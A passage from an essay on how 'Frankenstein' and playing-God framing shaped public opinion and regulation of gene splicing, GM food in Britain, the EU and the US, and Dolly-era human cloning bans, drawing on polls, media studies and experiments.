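The lobbyists also had better evidence than was available in 1976. Researchers had bred a strain of *E. coli* that died outside the laboratory, and tests of supposedly risky experiments at Fort Detrick, a high-security laboratory, were reassuring. News that gene splicing might produce human insulin showed the public a benefit it could understand. Monster imagery had helped put the issue on the agenda, but it did not counter the evidence that the danger was smaller than people had feared.

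Objections to creating life fared even worse. At a National Academy of Sciences forum in March 1977, protesters held up a banner about breeding a perfect race, and speakers warned that scientists would move on from microbes to people. Wald regretted that everyone turned "with relief" to the smaller question of safety. King shared many of the wider worries but chose to base his opposition on safety. He remembers once blurting out that the research was "sacrilegious" and immediately thinking he had undermined his whole analysis.

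## "Frankenstein food" in Britain, Europe and the United States

In May 1992 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates most American food, announced that it would not review genetically modified (GM) crops case by case. Sheldon Krimsky, the philosopher of science who had served on the Cambridge board fifteen years earlier, attacked the decision in the *New York Times* on 1 June, under the headline "Tomatoes May Be Dangerous to Your Health". On 16 June the paper printed a letter from Paul Lewis of Newton Center, Massachusetts, who agreed with Krimsky. "If they want to sell us Frankenfood," Lewis wrote, perhaps it was time to gather the villagers, light some torches and head to the castle.

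Lewis almost certainly coined the word in this sense. In *Franenfood*, a post to a mailing list about American English, Salovesh (1999) discusses a "Dr. Frankenfood" from a restaurant magazine three months earlier. That phrase described the creator of a customer who wants appetizers for dinner, and Salovesh sensibly treats it as a different word. Shapiro (1999) replied in *Frankenfood* that a newspaper database search had settled the question, and that Lewis had confirmed the coinage to the *Boston Globe* later in 1992.

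Lewis called Frankenstein a baron and gave him a castle and a mob, details that come from the films rather than from Shelley's novel. The image belongs to the traditional reading, in which the creation should never have existed and the neighbours should destroy it. Lewis made a much milder demand, that the FDA check each new crop before anyone sold it.

Americans bought the first GM whole food, the Flavr Savr tomato, despite the Frankenstein label. It went on sale in two shops on 21 May 1994, and each shop sold 3,000 pounds in three days (Abbasi, 2019, *Consumers' Response to Metaphoric Communication of Genetic Modification Technology*).

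### Britain before the headlines

Britain also accepted GM food calmly at first. Shops sold cheese made with an enzyme from GM yeast in the early 1990s, and two supermarket chains introduced GM tomato paste in 1995 and 1996. Howarth notes in *A 'superstorm'* that the paste outsold the ordinary kind. *The 'Great GM Food Debate'* (Durant and Lindsey, 2000), a study for the British parliament's science office, describes the public at the time as cautiously supportive.

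Two events in 1996 changed this. In March the health minister told parliament that a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, had most likely come from beef infected with BSE, or mad cow disease. People who had trusted official assurances about beef now had reason to doubt assurances about other foods. In the autumn, shipments of soya and maize began arriving from North America with GM and ordinary crops mixed together. Shoppers could decide not to buy labelled GM tomato paste, but they could not avoid unlabelled soya, which manufacturers put into many processed foods. Durant and Lindsey think this shifted the issue from consumer choice to the lack of it.

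Events came quickly in 1998:

- In April the frozen-food chain Iceland removed GM ingredients from its own-label products.
- In June Prince Charles called for a public debate, in a newspaper article arguing that genetic modification took mankind into realms that belong to God.
- In July English Nature, the government's wildlife adviser, asked for a three-year moratorium on commercial planting.
- In August the House of Commons restaurants banned GM food, and the scientist Arpad Pusztai appeared on television.
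- In September European Union (EU) rules on labelling GM ingredients took effect, after several years of negotiation.
- In November *The Guardian* published leaked research in which Monsanto, the biggest GM seed company, learned that the British public was turning against its products.

Pusztai, who worked at the Rowett Research Institute in Aberdeen, said in an ITV documentary that GM potatoes had damaged the immune systems of rats. He had not published the experiments, and the institute suspended him. On 12 February 1999 *The Guardian* printed a letter supporting him, which an environmental group had organised and 22 scientists had signed. A few days later *The Independent* ran a scathing review of the work by a professor of nutrition. That spring the Royal Society, Britain's academy of science, judged the experiments flawed.

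The Prince's article is the clearest use of creation framing in the British dispute. Howarth treats it and the Pusztai documentary as the two triggers that got newspapers to take sides. The article questioned whether people have the right to alter living things, while the documentary raised fears that the food was poisonous and that the authorities had silenced Pusztai for saying so. Most later coverage took up the fears raised by the documentary.

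### February 1999

The *Daily Mail* launched its campaign on 6 February, promising "to alert the public to the dangers of genetically modified 'Frankenstein' foods". The *Independent on Sunday* followed the next day with "Stop GM Foods: Modified Crops 'Out of Control'". The *Mirror* joined on 15 February and, a day later, called Tony Blair "The Prime Monster" on its front page after he said he ate GM food and thought it safe. GM food led the national press and the broadcast news for seven to ten days. Greenpeace dumped four tonnes of GM soya outside Blair's front door.

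Durant and Lindsey collected the 1,854 articles about genetics and biotechnology that eleven newspapers printed from 8 January to 8 June 1999. They classed eight of the papers as campaigning, openly or not, and three (*The Times*, *The Sunday Times* and *The Daily Telegraph*) as simply reporting. These two groups differed more than tabloids and broadsheets did. News about GM food made up 25 percent of these articles in the campaigning papers and 33 percent in the others. Opinion pieces and readers' letters that discussed GM food, or brought it into a related subject, made up 40 percent in the campaigning papers and 29 percent in the others.

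Timing is better evidence that the campaigning papers led the coverage. In January, before the story broke, about a third of their output was commentary, while the other papers printed no commentary. The campaigning papers were also first with most of the new angles, including the science minister Lord Sainsbury's investments in the industry, though *The Guardian* had to apologise for reporting that he controlled the patent on a gene used in Pusztai's potatoes.

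Specialist science reporters wrote 10 percent of the news articles over the five months, according to the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology's *Science in the Media*, and none on the two days when the story broke. Political correspondents wrote 32 percent. By then the Conservative opposition had demanded a moratorium, so GM food was a party dispute as well as a food scare.

Durant and Lindsey write that only the campaigning papers referred to the harmful effects of "Frankenfoods", but their own examples don't fully support this. *The Daily Telegraph*, which they class as non-campaigning, ran the headline "Alarm over 'Frankenstein' foods" on 12 February. It kept "Frankenstein" in quotation marks, which is how a phrase usually spreads from people who mean it to people who are only reporting it.

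Campaigners who used the term "Frankenstein food" mostly made modest demands. The *Mail* called for a moratorium and an independent assessment of the risks. The *Independent on Sunday* called for a three-year freeze and clear labels. The *Mirror*'s slogan was "Label Frankenstein Food", though labelling would be a weak response to food that was truly monstrous. These papers seem to have come to use the phrase as little more than a rude name for GM food, and readers may have understood it that way too.

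The language also gave ministers something to attack. Blair complained of "two weeks of misinformation", and the cabinet minister Jack Cunningham accused the media of mass hysteria. On the BBC's *Question Time*, the comedian Jo Brand mocked the tabloids for their cartoonish pictures and words like "Frankenstein". The government still changed its policy. It reviewed the committee that advised it on releasing GM crops, set up two new genetics commissions and tightened its rules in many areas.

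### Whether opinion moved first

The best opinion figures come from Mintel, a market research company that asked British adults which food safety issue worried them most. In 1998, 36 percent named GM food. Eight months later 47 percent did, as Just Food reported. The share who named BSE hardly changed, at about 36 percent.

The February headlines cannot explain the first figure, because more than a third of adults already ranked GM food as their top worry in 1998, about as many as named a disease that was killing people. Research for Monsanto by Stanley Greenberg, a pollster who had also advised Blair and Bill Clinton, supports this. FWi's *Public attitude hardens against GM food* (1998) described negative attitudes as "rising dramatically" in November. Howarth quotes the company acknowledging a "societal-wide collapse of support", and also dates the collapse in sales of labelled GM food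 to before the newspaper campaigns.

The headlines may have caused some of the 11-point rise that followed. Mintel's second survey probably came after them, because Mintel mentions supermarkets removing GM ingredients, and the big chains mostly did that in March 1999. But the same months included the scientists' letter, the row over Lord Sainsbury and a leaked report about farmland birds, so the Mintel figures can't show how much of the rise was due to the word "Frankenstein" rather than the news it accompanied.

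In the same surveys, support for a labelling rule did not rise with worry about GM food. Three-quarters of adults definitely agreed that GM food should carry clear labels, but this share fell slightly over the eight months in which worry rose sharply. Mintel suggests that people felt less need for labels once supermarkets were taking the ingredients out.

Durant and Lindsey base their picture of a mildly favourable British public partly on the European Commission's 1996 Eurobarometer survey, which covered every member state. They judge that by late 1999 the mood had become one of "sceptical disapproval". Between those years support for GM food fell in most of the EU, including countries where few people read the *Daily Mail*. A British tabloid phrase can't be the main reason for a European trend, though campaigners elsewhere had their own slogans.

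Newspaper editors also paid attention to what their readers thought. The *Mail* and the *Express* were in a fierce circulation war, and Durant and Lindsey doubt that any paper would have campaigned on GM food without expecting readers to agree. They mention that *The Sunday Times* had earlier campaigned alone, without success, against the accepted science on AIDS. In their account, public concern and press coverage reinforced each other. That is plausible, but they studied what newspapers printed, not how it affected readers. A stronger test would have followed readers of the *Mail* and similar readers of *The Times* through February to see whether the *Mail* readers changed their minds more.

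Durant and Lindsey make a firmer claim about BSE, saying the coverage "strongly confirms" that it was an important cause of the debate. A quarter of the January articles on GM food mentioned BSE, as did 13 percent of those over the whole period. These figures show that journalists made the connection, but polls are better evidence that the public did. Around the start of February, a MORI poll found that most people did not trust ministers to make the right decisions about food safety, and almost a third of Mintel's respondents said that you can't trust what the government says about GM food.

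### What the shops and the law did

Supermarkets acted before legislators did. After Iceland's early move, the major chains withdrew GM ingredients from their own brands in the spring of 1999, and most food manufacturers followed. They had reason to do this even without majority demand. Almost a fifth of Mintel's respondents said they would never knowingly eat GM food or give it to their families. Supermarkets had good reason to fear losing that many customers and little to gain by keeping GM ingredients, since GM soya was no cheaper or tastier for shoppers. A metaphor that hardened a minority's opposition could therefore have changed what the shops sold without changing average opinion much. This is probably the most plausible way the "Frankenstein" headlines had an effect, although nobody has shown that they did.

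In November 1999 the British government, which never banned GM crops, agreed with the industry to delay commercial planting until large field trials had measured the crops' effects on wildlife. The idea of a pause to study wildlife had come from English Nature sixteen months earlier. As in Cambridge, where the ordinance dealt with gut bacteria and sick workers, the monster metaphor contributed nothing to the content of the policy.

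The EU stopped approving new GM crops in October 1998, before the February headlines, and did not resume until May 2004. Enough member governments withheld the votes needed for approval to create a moratorium, though no law imposed one. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block approvals until the EU had proper rules on labelling and traceability. Britain did not join them, although it had some of the most lurid headlines in Europe.

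Those rules came in 2003. Companies must label food that contains GM ingredients or comes from GM crops, even a refined oil in which no altered DNA remains. The only exception is for accidental traces of up to 0.9 percent of an ingredient. Companies must also keep records of GM products at every sale, so that inspectors can trace a shipment to its source. The rules addressed the problem of the mixed soya, but by then they applied to few products in European shops, because supermarkets had already stopped stocking GM food. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained about the moratorium to the World Trade Organization, whose panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had unduly delayed its approvals.

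This was a success for people who wanted labels and checks, but not for those who wanted GM food on sale under strict rules, because the market for it had disappeared. When people use monster language to win support for regulation, private companies may abandon the product before the regulation arrives.

### The same word in America

The word also reached American readers in 1999, when *U.S. News & World Report* ran "The Curse of Frankenfood" and *Newsweek* ran "Frankenstein Foods?" Protesters used a second monster name, "terminator", for a genetic trait that makes a crop's seeds sterile so that farmers must buy new ones. Here too, a company gave in to pressure without a law requiring it to. Monsanto announced in October 1999 that it would not sell seeds with this trait, after the Rockefeller Foundation, which funds crop research for poor countries, urged it to give the idea up.

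Federal rules barely changed. The FDA held public meetings at the end of 1999, and in January 2001 it proposed requiring companies to notify it before selling a new GM food, but it never finalised the rule. Californians narrowly rejected compulsory labelling in a 2012 referendum. Congress passed a national disclosure law in 2016, largely to override a stricter one in Vermont, and had companies use the word "bioengineered".

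*Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food* (Scott, Inbar and Rozin, 2016) found that 64 percent of Americans opposed genetic engineering in 2013. The question covered engineering animals as well as plants, which probably raised the opposition. The paper also cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 37 percent of the public, and 88 percent of scientists, thought GM food safe to eat. Americans do appear to be more accepting than Europeans. Still, a country can leave its law on a technology almost unchanged for decades even when most people disapprove of it and the press calls it by a monster's name.

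Institutions explain much of the difference. In Europe, elected governments voted on each crop, so a few worried governments could block approvals. In America, the FDA had decided in 1992 that most GM foods needed no special approval, so opponents had to persuade an agency or Congress to act. By 1999 American farmers were growing GM soya on about half their soya land, while European farmers had hardly started growing GM crops. American farmers and the food industry therefore had a great deal to lose from new restrictions.

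Trust also differed, as the United States had no scandal like BSE in the 1990s. It is hard to say how much this mattered compared with the voting rules, because both would have pushed policy in the same direction and there are only two cases to compare. It is even harder to count retailers' decisions as a separate cause, since British supermarkets were partly responding to the same loss of trust. Still, the metaphor alone was not enough to produce a law in the United States, even though "Frankenfood" was an American word.

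### Experiments on words and pictures

Experiments can hold the institutions constant, although none of the following ones tested "Frankenfood" against a plain name.

One experiment tested a picture that often accompanies the word. Researchers gave 981 American adults the same short article in favour of GM food, with either a photograph of a ripe red apple, the same apple with a syringe of green liquid stuck into it, or no picture. They then asked how much people avoided GM food, for example whether they checked that the food they bought was not modified. Avoidance scores averaged 2.21 with the plain apple, 2.45 with the syringe and 2.59 with no picture. Only the difference between the plain apple and no picture was statistically significant. With a standard deviation of about 1.6, its effect size is roughly 0.24.

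The sinister picture therefore did not make people less favourable to GM food than no picture did, though it may have reduced the benefit of showing an apple. Among people who thought GM food unsafe or weren't sure, those who saw the syringe had weaker positive feelings about it than those who saw the plain apple, but their negative feelings were no stronger. The article was favourable throughout, so a syringe next to a hostile article might have a larger effect. The researchers took their questions from a longer questionnaire that also covered government regulation, but left out the questions on regulation.

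Abbasi designed 16 advertisements that used metaphors to promote GM technology, either as progress or as protection against contamination. He showed them all to students, then showed eight to the general public. The students preferred metaphors based on man-made objects, and liked the advertisements better when the text explained the image fully. The public preferred the advertisements about protection, and how believable an advertisement seemed mattered a lot. Abbasi concludes that careful design could substantially improve the technology's image. The preferences he reports don't fully support this, because people can like an advertisement and still not want the product.

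Direct claims about the food seem to persuade people better than images do. In two experiments in *The Effects of Framing on Consumers' Choice of GM Foods*, people read positive or negative statements about GM vegetables, said whether they agreed, and then chose between GM and ordinary vegetables. The statements shifted their choices quite easily. But a statement gives people a reason as well as a feeling, so this doesn't show that a metaphor alone would do the same. People also have less settled views about which vegetable to choose than about which law to support, and those with settled views tend to interpret new information as supporting them, as Druckman and Bolsen found in an experiment on GM food and nanotechnology.

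### People who say that evidence does not matter

Some people may oppose GM food however it is framed. Scott and colleagues asked people whether they opposed genetically engineering plants and animals, and whether it should be prohibited "no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". They called those who said yes to both "absolutist". After excluding people who failed attention checks or contradicted themselves, they had 803 respondents. Absolutists made up 71 percent of the opponents and 46 percent of the whole sample.

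The absolutists were also the most disgusted. Participants read short scenes in which someone eats a GM tomato, apple or tuna, or drinks GM milk, and rated their disgust from 1 to 9. Absolutists averaged 5.48, other opponents 4.42 and supporters 2.62. Disgust predicted support for legal restrictions, such as a ban on sales, even among people who saw the same risks and benefits. If this finding is right, an image that makes food seem revolting could increase support for a ban without changing how dangerous people think the food is.

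In three of the four scenes, people were more disgusted when the eater did not know that the food was modified. Scott and colleagues had not expected this and suspect that readers sensed deception by the seller. This fits the British story well, because people in 1996 were angry that nobody had told them the soya was there.

Later surveys by the same team covered three countries. Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2019), in *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*, reported these shares:

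| Country | Not opposed | Opposed, but would weigh risks and benefits | Opposed whatever the risks and benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 35% | 12% | 53% |
| Germany | 17% | 10% | 73% |
| France | 9% | 6% | 85% |

These figures are hard to take literally, because they would mean that five in six French adults would refuse GM food even if it were harmless and enormously useful. Scott and colleagues got similar answers about fishing in the earlier American survey, from 2013, where 72 percent said that methods that kill dolphins should be prohibited regardless of the consequences. This suggests that many people probably tick "no matter how great the benefits" to show that they feel strongly, or because they don't believe the benefits exist.

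Other psychologists have raised similar objections. *No absolutism here* (2016), a reply to Scott and colleagues, points out that the best predictor of opposition in their own data was how harmful people thought GM food was, not how disgusting they thought it was. Another group argued that the absolutist answers came from a misunderstanding between researcher and respondent, and found that people thinking about GM food mostly feel worry and suspicion, and almost never disgust.

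On balance, the critics have the better case about what drives most opponents. Scott and colleagues showed that disgust correlates with opposition, but people may feel disgusted because they already think the food is dangerous. They argue that the influence runs in both directions, citing evidence that absolutists are also more easily disgusted by things unrelated to GM food. The difference between absolutists and other opponents was modest, with an effect size of 0.33.

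The team's later work also makes the opposition look less absolute. In their 2019 presentation, Inbar and colleagues reported that people's attitudes shifted after arguments that directly answered moral objections. Opponents can therefore respond to reasons, even if facts about safety are the wrong ones to offer. Campaigners who talk of playing God may find an audience ready to support a ban, but the other side can answer that argument.

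Absolute opposition to a technology can also do harm when the benefits are real. Opponents of genetic modification have strongly resisted golden rice, a crop engineered to supply vitamin A to people in poor countries who lack it.

### The label in 2026

The legal category of the genetically modified organism (GMO) has outlasted the "Frankenstein food" headlines. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the category includes crops made with newer gene-editing tools, which can change a few letters of a plant's DNA without adding a gene from another species. The ruling made these crops subject to rules that Europeans had written with the older crops in mind.

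England relaxed its GM rules first. A 2023 law exempted "precision bred" organisms, a new category for those whose genetic changes could also have arisen through traditional breeding. Detailed regulations opened the market to such plants in November 2025, with no requirement to label the food as precision bred. Scotland and Wales kept the old rules.

The EU followed on 17 June 2026 with Regulation 2026/1388. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) describes it as the end of a long and complex process. The regulation divides plants made with "new genomic techniques" into two groups. Plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could have produced will count as conventional once officials verify this. Plants with larger or more complex changes stay under the GMO rules and need a risk assessment and an authorisation.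 The regulation will apply two years after it enters into force, so not before mid-2028.

The new law reflects the old dispute. At parliament's request, it excludes crops engineered to tolerate weedkillers or produce their own insecticide from the conventional group, however small the genetic change, according to the European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026). Those were the main traits of the crops Europeans fought over in the 1990s. Gene-edited farm animals and microbes still have no separate regulatory route.

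Both sides still choose their words with care. Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel prize for the gene-editing tool CRISPR, has compared it to a surgical scalpel, while others have compared the older methods to a blacksmith's hammer. The term "precision breeding", which appears in the title of an act of parliament, conveys much the same idea. Opponents prefer the plainer "new GMOs". EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) reported their complaint that the vote abolished minimum rights for consumers, breeders and the food sector. After 27 years of labels, court cases and supermarket policies, "GMO" apparently sounds bad enough that opponents don't need to mention Frankenstein.

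The law doesn't always follow the public's dislikes. When researchers asked people to compare ways of developing crops, they viewed mutagenesis least favourably. In mutagenesis, breeders use radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations and keep the useful ones. Breeders have done this for decades, and the EU exempts the long-established forms from its GMO rules. Few shoppers have heard of mutagenesis, and no newspaper has campaigned for labels on crops bred this way.

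## Dolly the sheep and the bans on human cloning

Nobody has credibly cloned a human being, yet by 2005 more than forty countries had laws or official guidelines against it. Newspapers had spent years comparing cloning to *Frankenstein* and *Brave New World*. The bans are weaker evidence for the effect of monster and creation framing than they may seem, because some of the laws were older than the headlines and the US Congress passed no ban.

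### How scientists made Dolly

Dolly the sheep was born on 5 July 1996 at the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh. Ian Wilmut and his colleagues made her by somatic cell nuclear transfer (SCNT). They removed the nucleus, which holds nearly all of a cell's DNA, from a sheep's egg and replaced it with the nucleus of an udder cell from a six-year-old ewe. They then made the egg divide as if a sperm had fertilised it, and placed the embryo in another sheep. It took 277 attempts to produce one lamb.

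Biologists had cloned frogs by nuclear transfer in 1952 and cattle and sheep in the 1980s, but the farm animals came from the cells of early embryos. Dolly was the first animal cloned from an adult's cell. If the method worked in people, someone could copy a person who had already lived, as in most of the frightening stories.

Reproductive cloning means putting a cloned human embryo in a womb to produce a child. Research cloning means growing the embryo for a few days and then taking its stem cells. Taking these cells, which can turn into many kinds of tissue, destroys the embryo. People often call this work "therapeutic cloning" when the aim is to treat the patient who supplied the nucleus.

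Cloning a child and cloning an embryo for research are identical procedures until the last step, but people object to them for different reasons. *Cloning* (Javitt, Suthers and Hudson, 2005) reports that only 1 to 4 percent of cloned animal embryos led to live births, and that the clones had more severe birth defects than other animals. This is a strong argument against trying to clone a child, but it doesn't apply to research cloning, where the main objection is that an embryo dies.

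### The headlines of February 1997

*The Observer* broke the story on 23 February 1997. The next day the online magazine *Salon* published an interview with Wilmut headed "Dr Frankenstein, I presume?", in which Wilmut called the fearful reactions "over the top". *The Influence of Popular Cultural Imagery on Public Attitudes Towards Cloning* (Nerlich, Clarke and Dingwall, 1999) traced many of the images that followed to a few talkative commentators. Patrick Dixon, a lecturer on gene technology, gave *The Times* a list of people who might want clones. The press soon had a stock cast of dictators (usually Hitler or Saddam Hussein), rich megalomaniacs, bereaved families and people in need of spare organs. Lee Silver, a biologist at Princeton, told a reporter that "all of science fiction is true" and appeared on 23 talk shows in two weeks.

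In January 1998 Richard Seed, an American physicist with no experience in genetics, announced that he would open a cloning clinic. He reportedly spoke of becoming one with God, and a British television programme introduced him as a "modern day Frankenstein".

Who is to blame differs among these stories. Victor Frankenstein works alone and makes one creature. In *Brave New World* the state produces people in batches, and in *The Boys from Brazil* Nazis raise copies of Hitler. In the last two, the clones are tools or victims, and the danger comes from whoever had them made.

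Politicians used creation framing in more dignified language. President Clinton asked Americans to "resist the temptation to replicate ourselves". In November 1997 the member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for science and culture, unanimously declared reproductive cloning "contrary to human dignity".

Nerlich and colleagues argue that science fiction shaped public attitudes. They studied newspaper articles, websites and a set of British focus groups from 1998, in which people used film titles as shorthand for their worries. This is good evidence that people used the stories to express fear, but it can't show that the stories caused it. Nelkin and Lindee, in *Cloning in the Popular Imagination*, call Dolly a "Rorschach test", an inkblot in which people see what is already on their minds. If they are right, the headlines mostly brought out fears that people already had.

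### Opinion before and after

Polls from the month of the announcement already found overwhelming opposition to human cloning. The Center for Genetics and Society's *CGS Summary of Public Opinion Polls* lists an ABC survey in which 87 percent of Americans said it should not be allowed, and another in which 88 percent called it morally wrong. Gallup has asked a similar question nearly every May since 2001.

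| Year | Cloning humans is morally acceptable | Cloning animals is morally acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 7% | 31% |
| 2010 | 9% | 31% |
| 2018 | 16% | 40% |
| 2025 | 8% | 34% |
| 2026 | 9% | 27% |

Acceptance of human cloning has never exceeded 16 percent, the level it reached in 2018. Acceptance of animal cloning was at its lowest recorded level in 2026, but probably for reasons that have little to do with cloning. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* (2026) reports that acceptance of birth control, gambling, teenage sex and having a baby outside marriage also fell significantly that year.

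It is unlikely that a few days of frightening coverage turned people against cloning. This can't be ruled out from the polls of February 1997, which were taken after the first headlines, but opposition created by the headlines should have weakened as the coverage died down. Instead, it has lasted for 29 years. Decades of novels and films may have prepared people to be hostile, but researchers have no similar public that grew up without them to compare.

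About as many people supported a law against human cloning as morally disapproved of it, whereas worry about GM food and support for labelling it changed independently. In January 2003, 86 percent of Americans told Gallup that cloning intended to produce a birth should be illegal.

Opposition was weaker when people had a sympathetic case in mind. *Towards an understanding of British public attitudes concerning human cloning* (Shepherd et al., 2007) used a 2003 survey of about 2,500 British adults. The survey described a young infertile couple who could have a child only by copying one partner's genes, and 38 percent said this should definitely or probably be allowed. The question followed three others about medical uses of cloning, which may have made people more willing to approve. In another British survey, whose scenario mentioned genetically modifying the woman's egg, only 12 percent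 thought that an infertile couple should take part in a cloning trial.

Shepherd and colleagues also ran ten focus groups. One man objected to "the Frankenstein thing" and said that scientists were playing God. Creation framing was common in these conversations, but other participants often challenged the complaint about interfering with nature, for example by asking what counts as natural. They found it harder to argue with the claim that an embryo is a human life, which was more likely to end the discussion.

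### Kass and the wisdom of repugnance

Few opponents of reproductive cloning mentioned its physical dangers, according to the Center for Genetics and Society. They more often said that it was simply wrong, threatened individuality or conflicted with their religion. The bioethicist Leon Kass thought people were right to trust their horror at cloning even if they could not fully explain it.

Kass made his case in "The Wisdom of Repugnance", an essay in *The New Republic* in June 1997. He admitted that revulsion is not an argument, and that people now calmly accept some things that once revolted them. But he argued that in crucial cases repugnance is "the emotional expression of deep wisdom, beyond reason's power fully to articulate it". One of his examples was incest between a father and his adult daughter. Most people would think it wrong even if there were no risk of birth defects in their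 children, so the revulsion seems to reflect something more than that risk.

He thought that cloning was similar, and his list of what repels people about it included "Frankensteinian hubris" and man playing God. He also argued that a cloned child would grow up in the shadow of someone who had already lived with the same genes. In his view, choosing a child's whole genetic makeup in advance would turn having children into a kind of manufacture and give parents too much power over who the child was meant to be.

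The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who wrote *Hiding from Humanity* (2004), gave probably the most serious reply to Kass. People have felt sincere disgust at Jews, gay men and interracial marriage, and they took that feeling for moral insight too. Disgust feels the same whether it responds to a real wrong or comes from prejudice. We therefore need some other test to tell which it is, and that test, rather than the disgust, would justify the law. Kass could rightly answer that every moral intuition can mislead, including good ones, but this makes repugnance a reason to look harder at a practice, not a reason to ban it.

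Other critics pointed to in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. Kass had opposed it in the early 1970s. The first IVF baby, Louise Brown, was born in 1978, and Americans came to widely accept the procedure after people met healthy children born from it. Gallup's figures show no such change for cloning, but they are weak evidence for Kass's view because nobody has met a cloned child.

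Some of the repugnance also came from a mistaken idea of what a clone would be. People in the 1998 focus groups described "photocopied" individuals coming off production lines. A human clone would be born as a baby, in effect a much younger identical twin of the person who supplied the nucleus. Disgust at mass-produced adult copies is poor evidence about the ethics of having such a baby.

Kass argues persuasively that people can recognise a wrong before they can explain it, but he offers no reliable way to tell when they have. Legislators did not need one here, because the risk to the child was reason enough for a ban. *Human Cloning* (Congressional Research Service, 2006) reports that in 2002 a presidential council chaired by Kass unanimously opposed reproductive cloning, although its members could not agree on why.

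### What the word "cloning" does to a poll

Public views on research cloning were much less settled, and pollsters could change the result by changing the name. New Scientist's *Biologists want to drop the word 'cloning'* (2006) describes a test by Kathy Hudson and her colleagues on more than 2,000 Americans. They asked half about taking stem cells from embryos produced by "cloning" and the other half about embryos produced by "SCNT". In the "cloning" group 29 percent approved, compared with 46 percent in the "SCNT" group.

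That 17-point gap is far larger than the effects in most metaphor experiments, but "cloning" is the ordinary name for the procedure, not a metaphor. The technical term probably raised approval partly by hiding what the procedure was. Hudson also asked about using the procedure to make babies, and approval was 10 percent when the question called it cloning and 24 percent when it called it SCNT. The biologists who wanted to drop the word "cloning" had hoped to separate their research from cloned babies, but the new term raised approval for both.

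In Australia, two polls that described the research differently got opposite results. According to BioEdge, a bioethics news site, 80 percent of people favoured the research when a pollster described it as "merging an unfertilised egg with a skin cell" and mentioned possible cures. In a poll for an institute that opposed the research, 51 percent were against "the cloning of human embryos as a source of stem cells" and 29 percent supported it. Support fell to 14 percent when people heard that the embryo would be destroyed. Because the two polls differed in several ways, they are weaker evidence about the effect of the word "cloning" than Hudson's test.

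Polls differed even on which kind of cloning had more support. In May 2002, Gallup found 34 percent in favour of cloning human embryos for medical research and 8 percent in favour of cloning to produce a birth. In a survey of 1,003 Americans reported in Levin's *Public Opinion and the Embryo Debates* (2008), 18 percent supported cloning for research and 25 percent supported it for birth. Levin's question stressed that research would destroy the embryo. He worked for a think tank critical of embryo research, but he did not claim that the public was on his side. Only 17 percent of his respondents said they were very familiar with stem cell research, and he concluded that most people had no firm view that either side could cite.

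Campaigners on both sides used the bad reputation of the word "cloning". In November 2006 Missouri voted on a constitutional amendment, supported by many scientists, to protect stem cell research. Its ballot title promised to "ban human cloning or attempted cloning". Opponents objected that it banned only the production of cloned babies and would allow somatic cell nuclear transfer (SCNT) in the laboratory. Baptist Press made the same objection before the vote. The amendment passed narrowly.

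### Why some bans passed and others stalled

Germany banned both kinds of cloning in its Embryo Protection Act of 1990, before Dolly was born, so newspaper stories about her cannot have caused the ban. In Europe generally, her birth led governments to act on a principle many of them already held. In January 1998, 19 members of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, signed a protocol against creating a human being "genetically identical to another human being, whether living or dead". The protocol left countries free to allow the cloning of cells for research.

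Britain passed its ban because of a court case. A 1990 law had put embryo research under a licensing authority, which was prepared to license research cloning but not reproductive cloning. The Pro-Life Alliance, an anti-abortion group, argued in court that this law did not cover cloned embryos, because no sperm had fertilised them. The High Court agreed in November 2001, which left the cloning of babies unregulated. Within three weeks Parliament passed the Human Reproductive Cloning Act, which made it a crime to place in a woman an embryo "created otherwise than by fertilisation". A higher court later ruled that the 1990 law had covered cloned embryos. The licensing authority issued its first licence for research cloning in August 2004, while calling reproductive cloning "abhorrent".

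On 4 March 1997, nine days after the *Observer* story, President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning. This changed little, because in 1996 Congress had stopped the health department from paying for research that created or destroyed embryos. Neither rule applied to private laboratories.

Seed's announcement in 1998 prompted bills to ban human cloning outright or impose a moratorium. Scientists, medical organisations and the biotechnology industry opposed them, and none passed. Two rival approaches then emerged:

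- The Weldon bill banned cloning for any purpose. The House of Representatives passed it in 2001 and again in 2003, but it stalled in the Senate.
- The Hatch bill banned reproductive cloning and allowed research cloning under ethical rules.

Under both bills, anyone who tried to clone a baby could have faced up to ten years in prison. Congress passed neither, even though almost nine in ten Americans wanted such cloning to be illegal.

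Each side preferred no law to the other side's law. Supporters of the Weldon bill argued that once laboratories were making cloned embryos, nobody could stop someone from implanting one. Many also thought that a narrow ban would give legal approval to creating human lives in order to destroy them. Supporters of the Hatch bill thought that a total ban would deny treatments to sick people. Their allies included 40 Nobel laureates, former president Gerald Ford and former first lady Nancy Reagan.

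Kentucky's legislature had the same argument in 2002. The lower house passed a total ban on cloning with little debate, and some members said afterwards that they had not realised it covered research. Once state senators understood this, they held hours of emotional hearings and amended the bill to protect some stem cell research. Senate Republican leaders opposed the amended bill, and it died.

The UN's negotiations failed for the same reason. Nearly every government opposed reproductive cloning, and in August 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty against it. The United States, Costa Rica and the Vatican wanted the treaty to cover research cloning as well, and neither version came to a vote. In March 2005 the General Assembly instead adopted a declaration against all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity", by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions.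 The declaration was not binding, and Britain said it would continue research cloning.

American states had more success with narrow bans. By April 2006, 13 states prohibited reproductive cloning, but only six of those clearly prohibited research cloning too.

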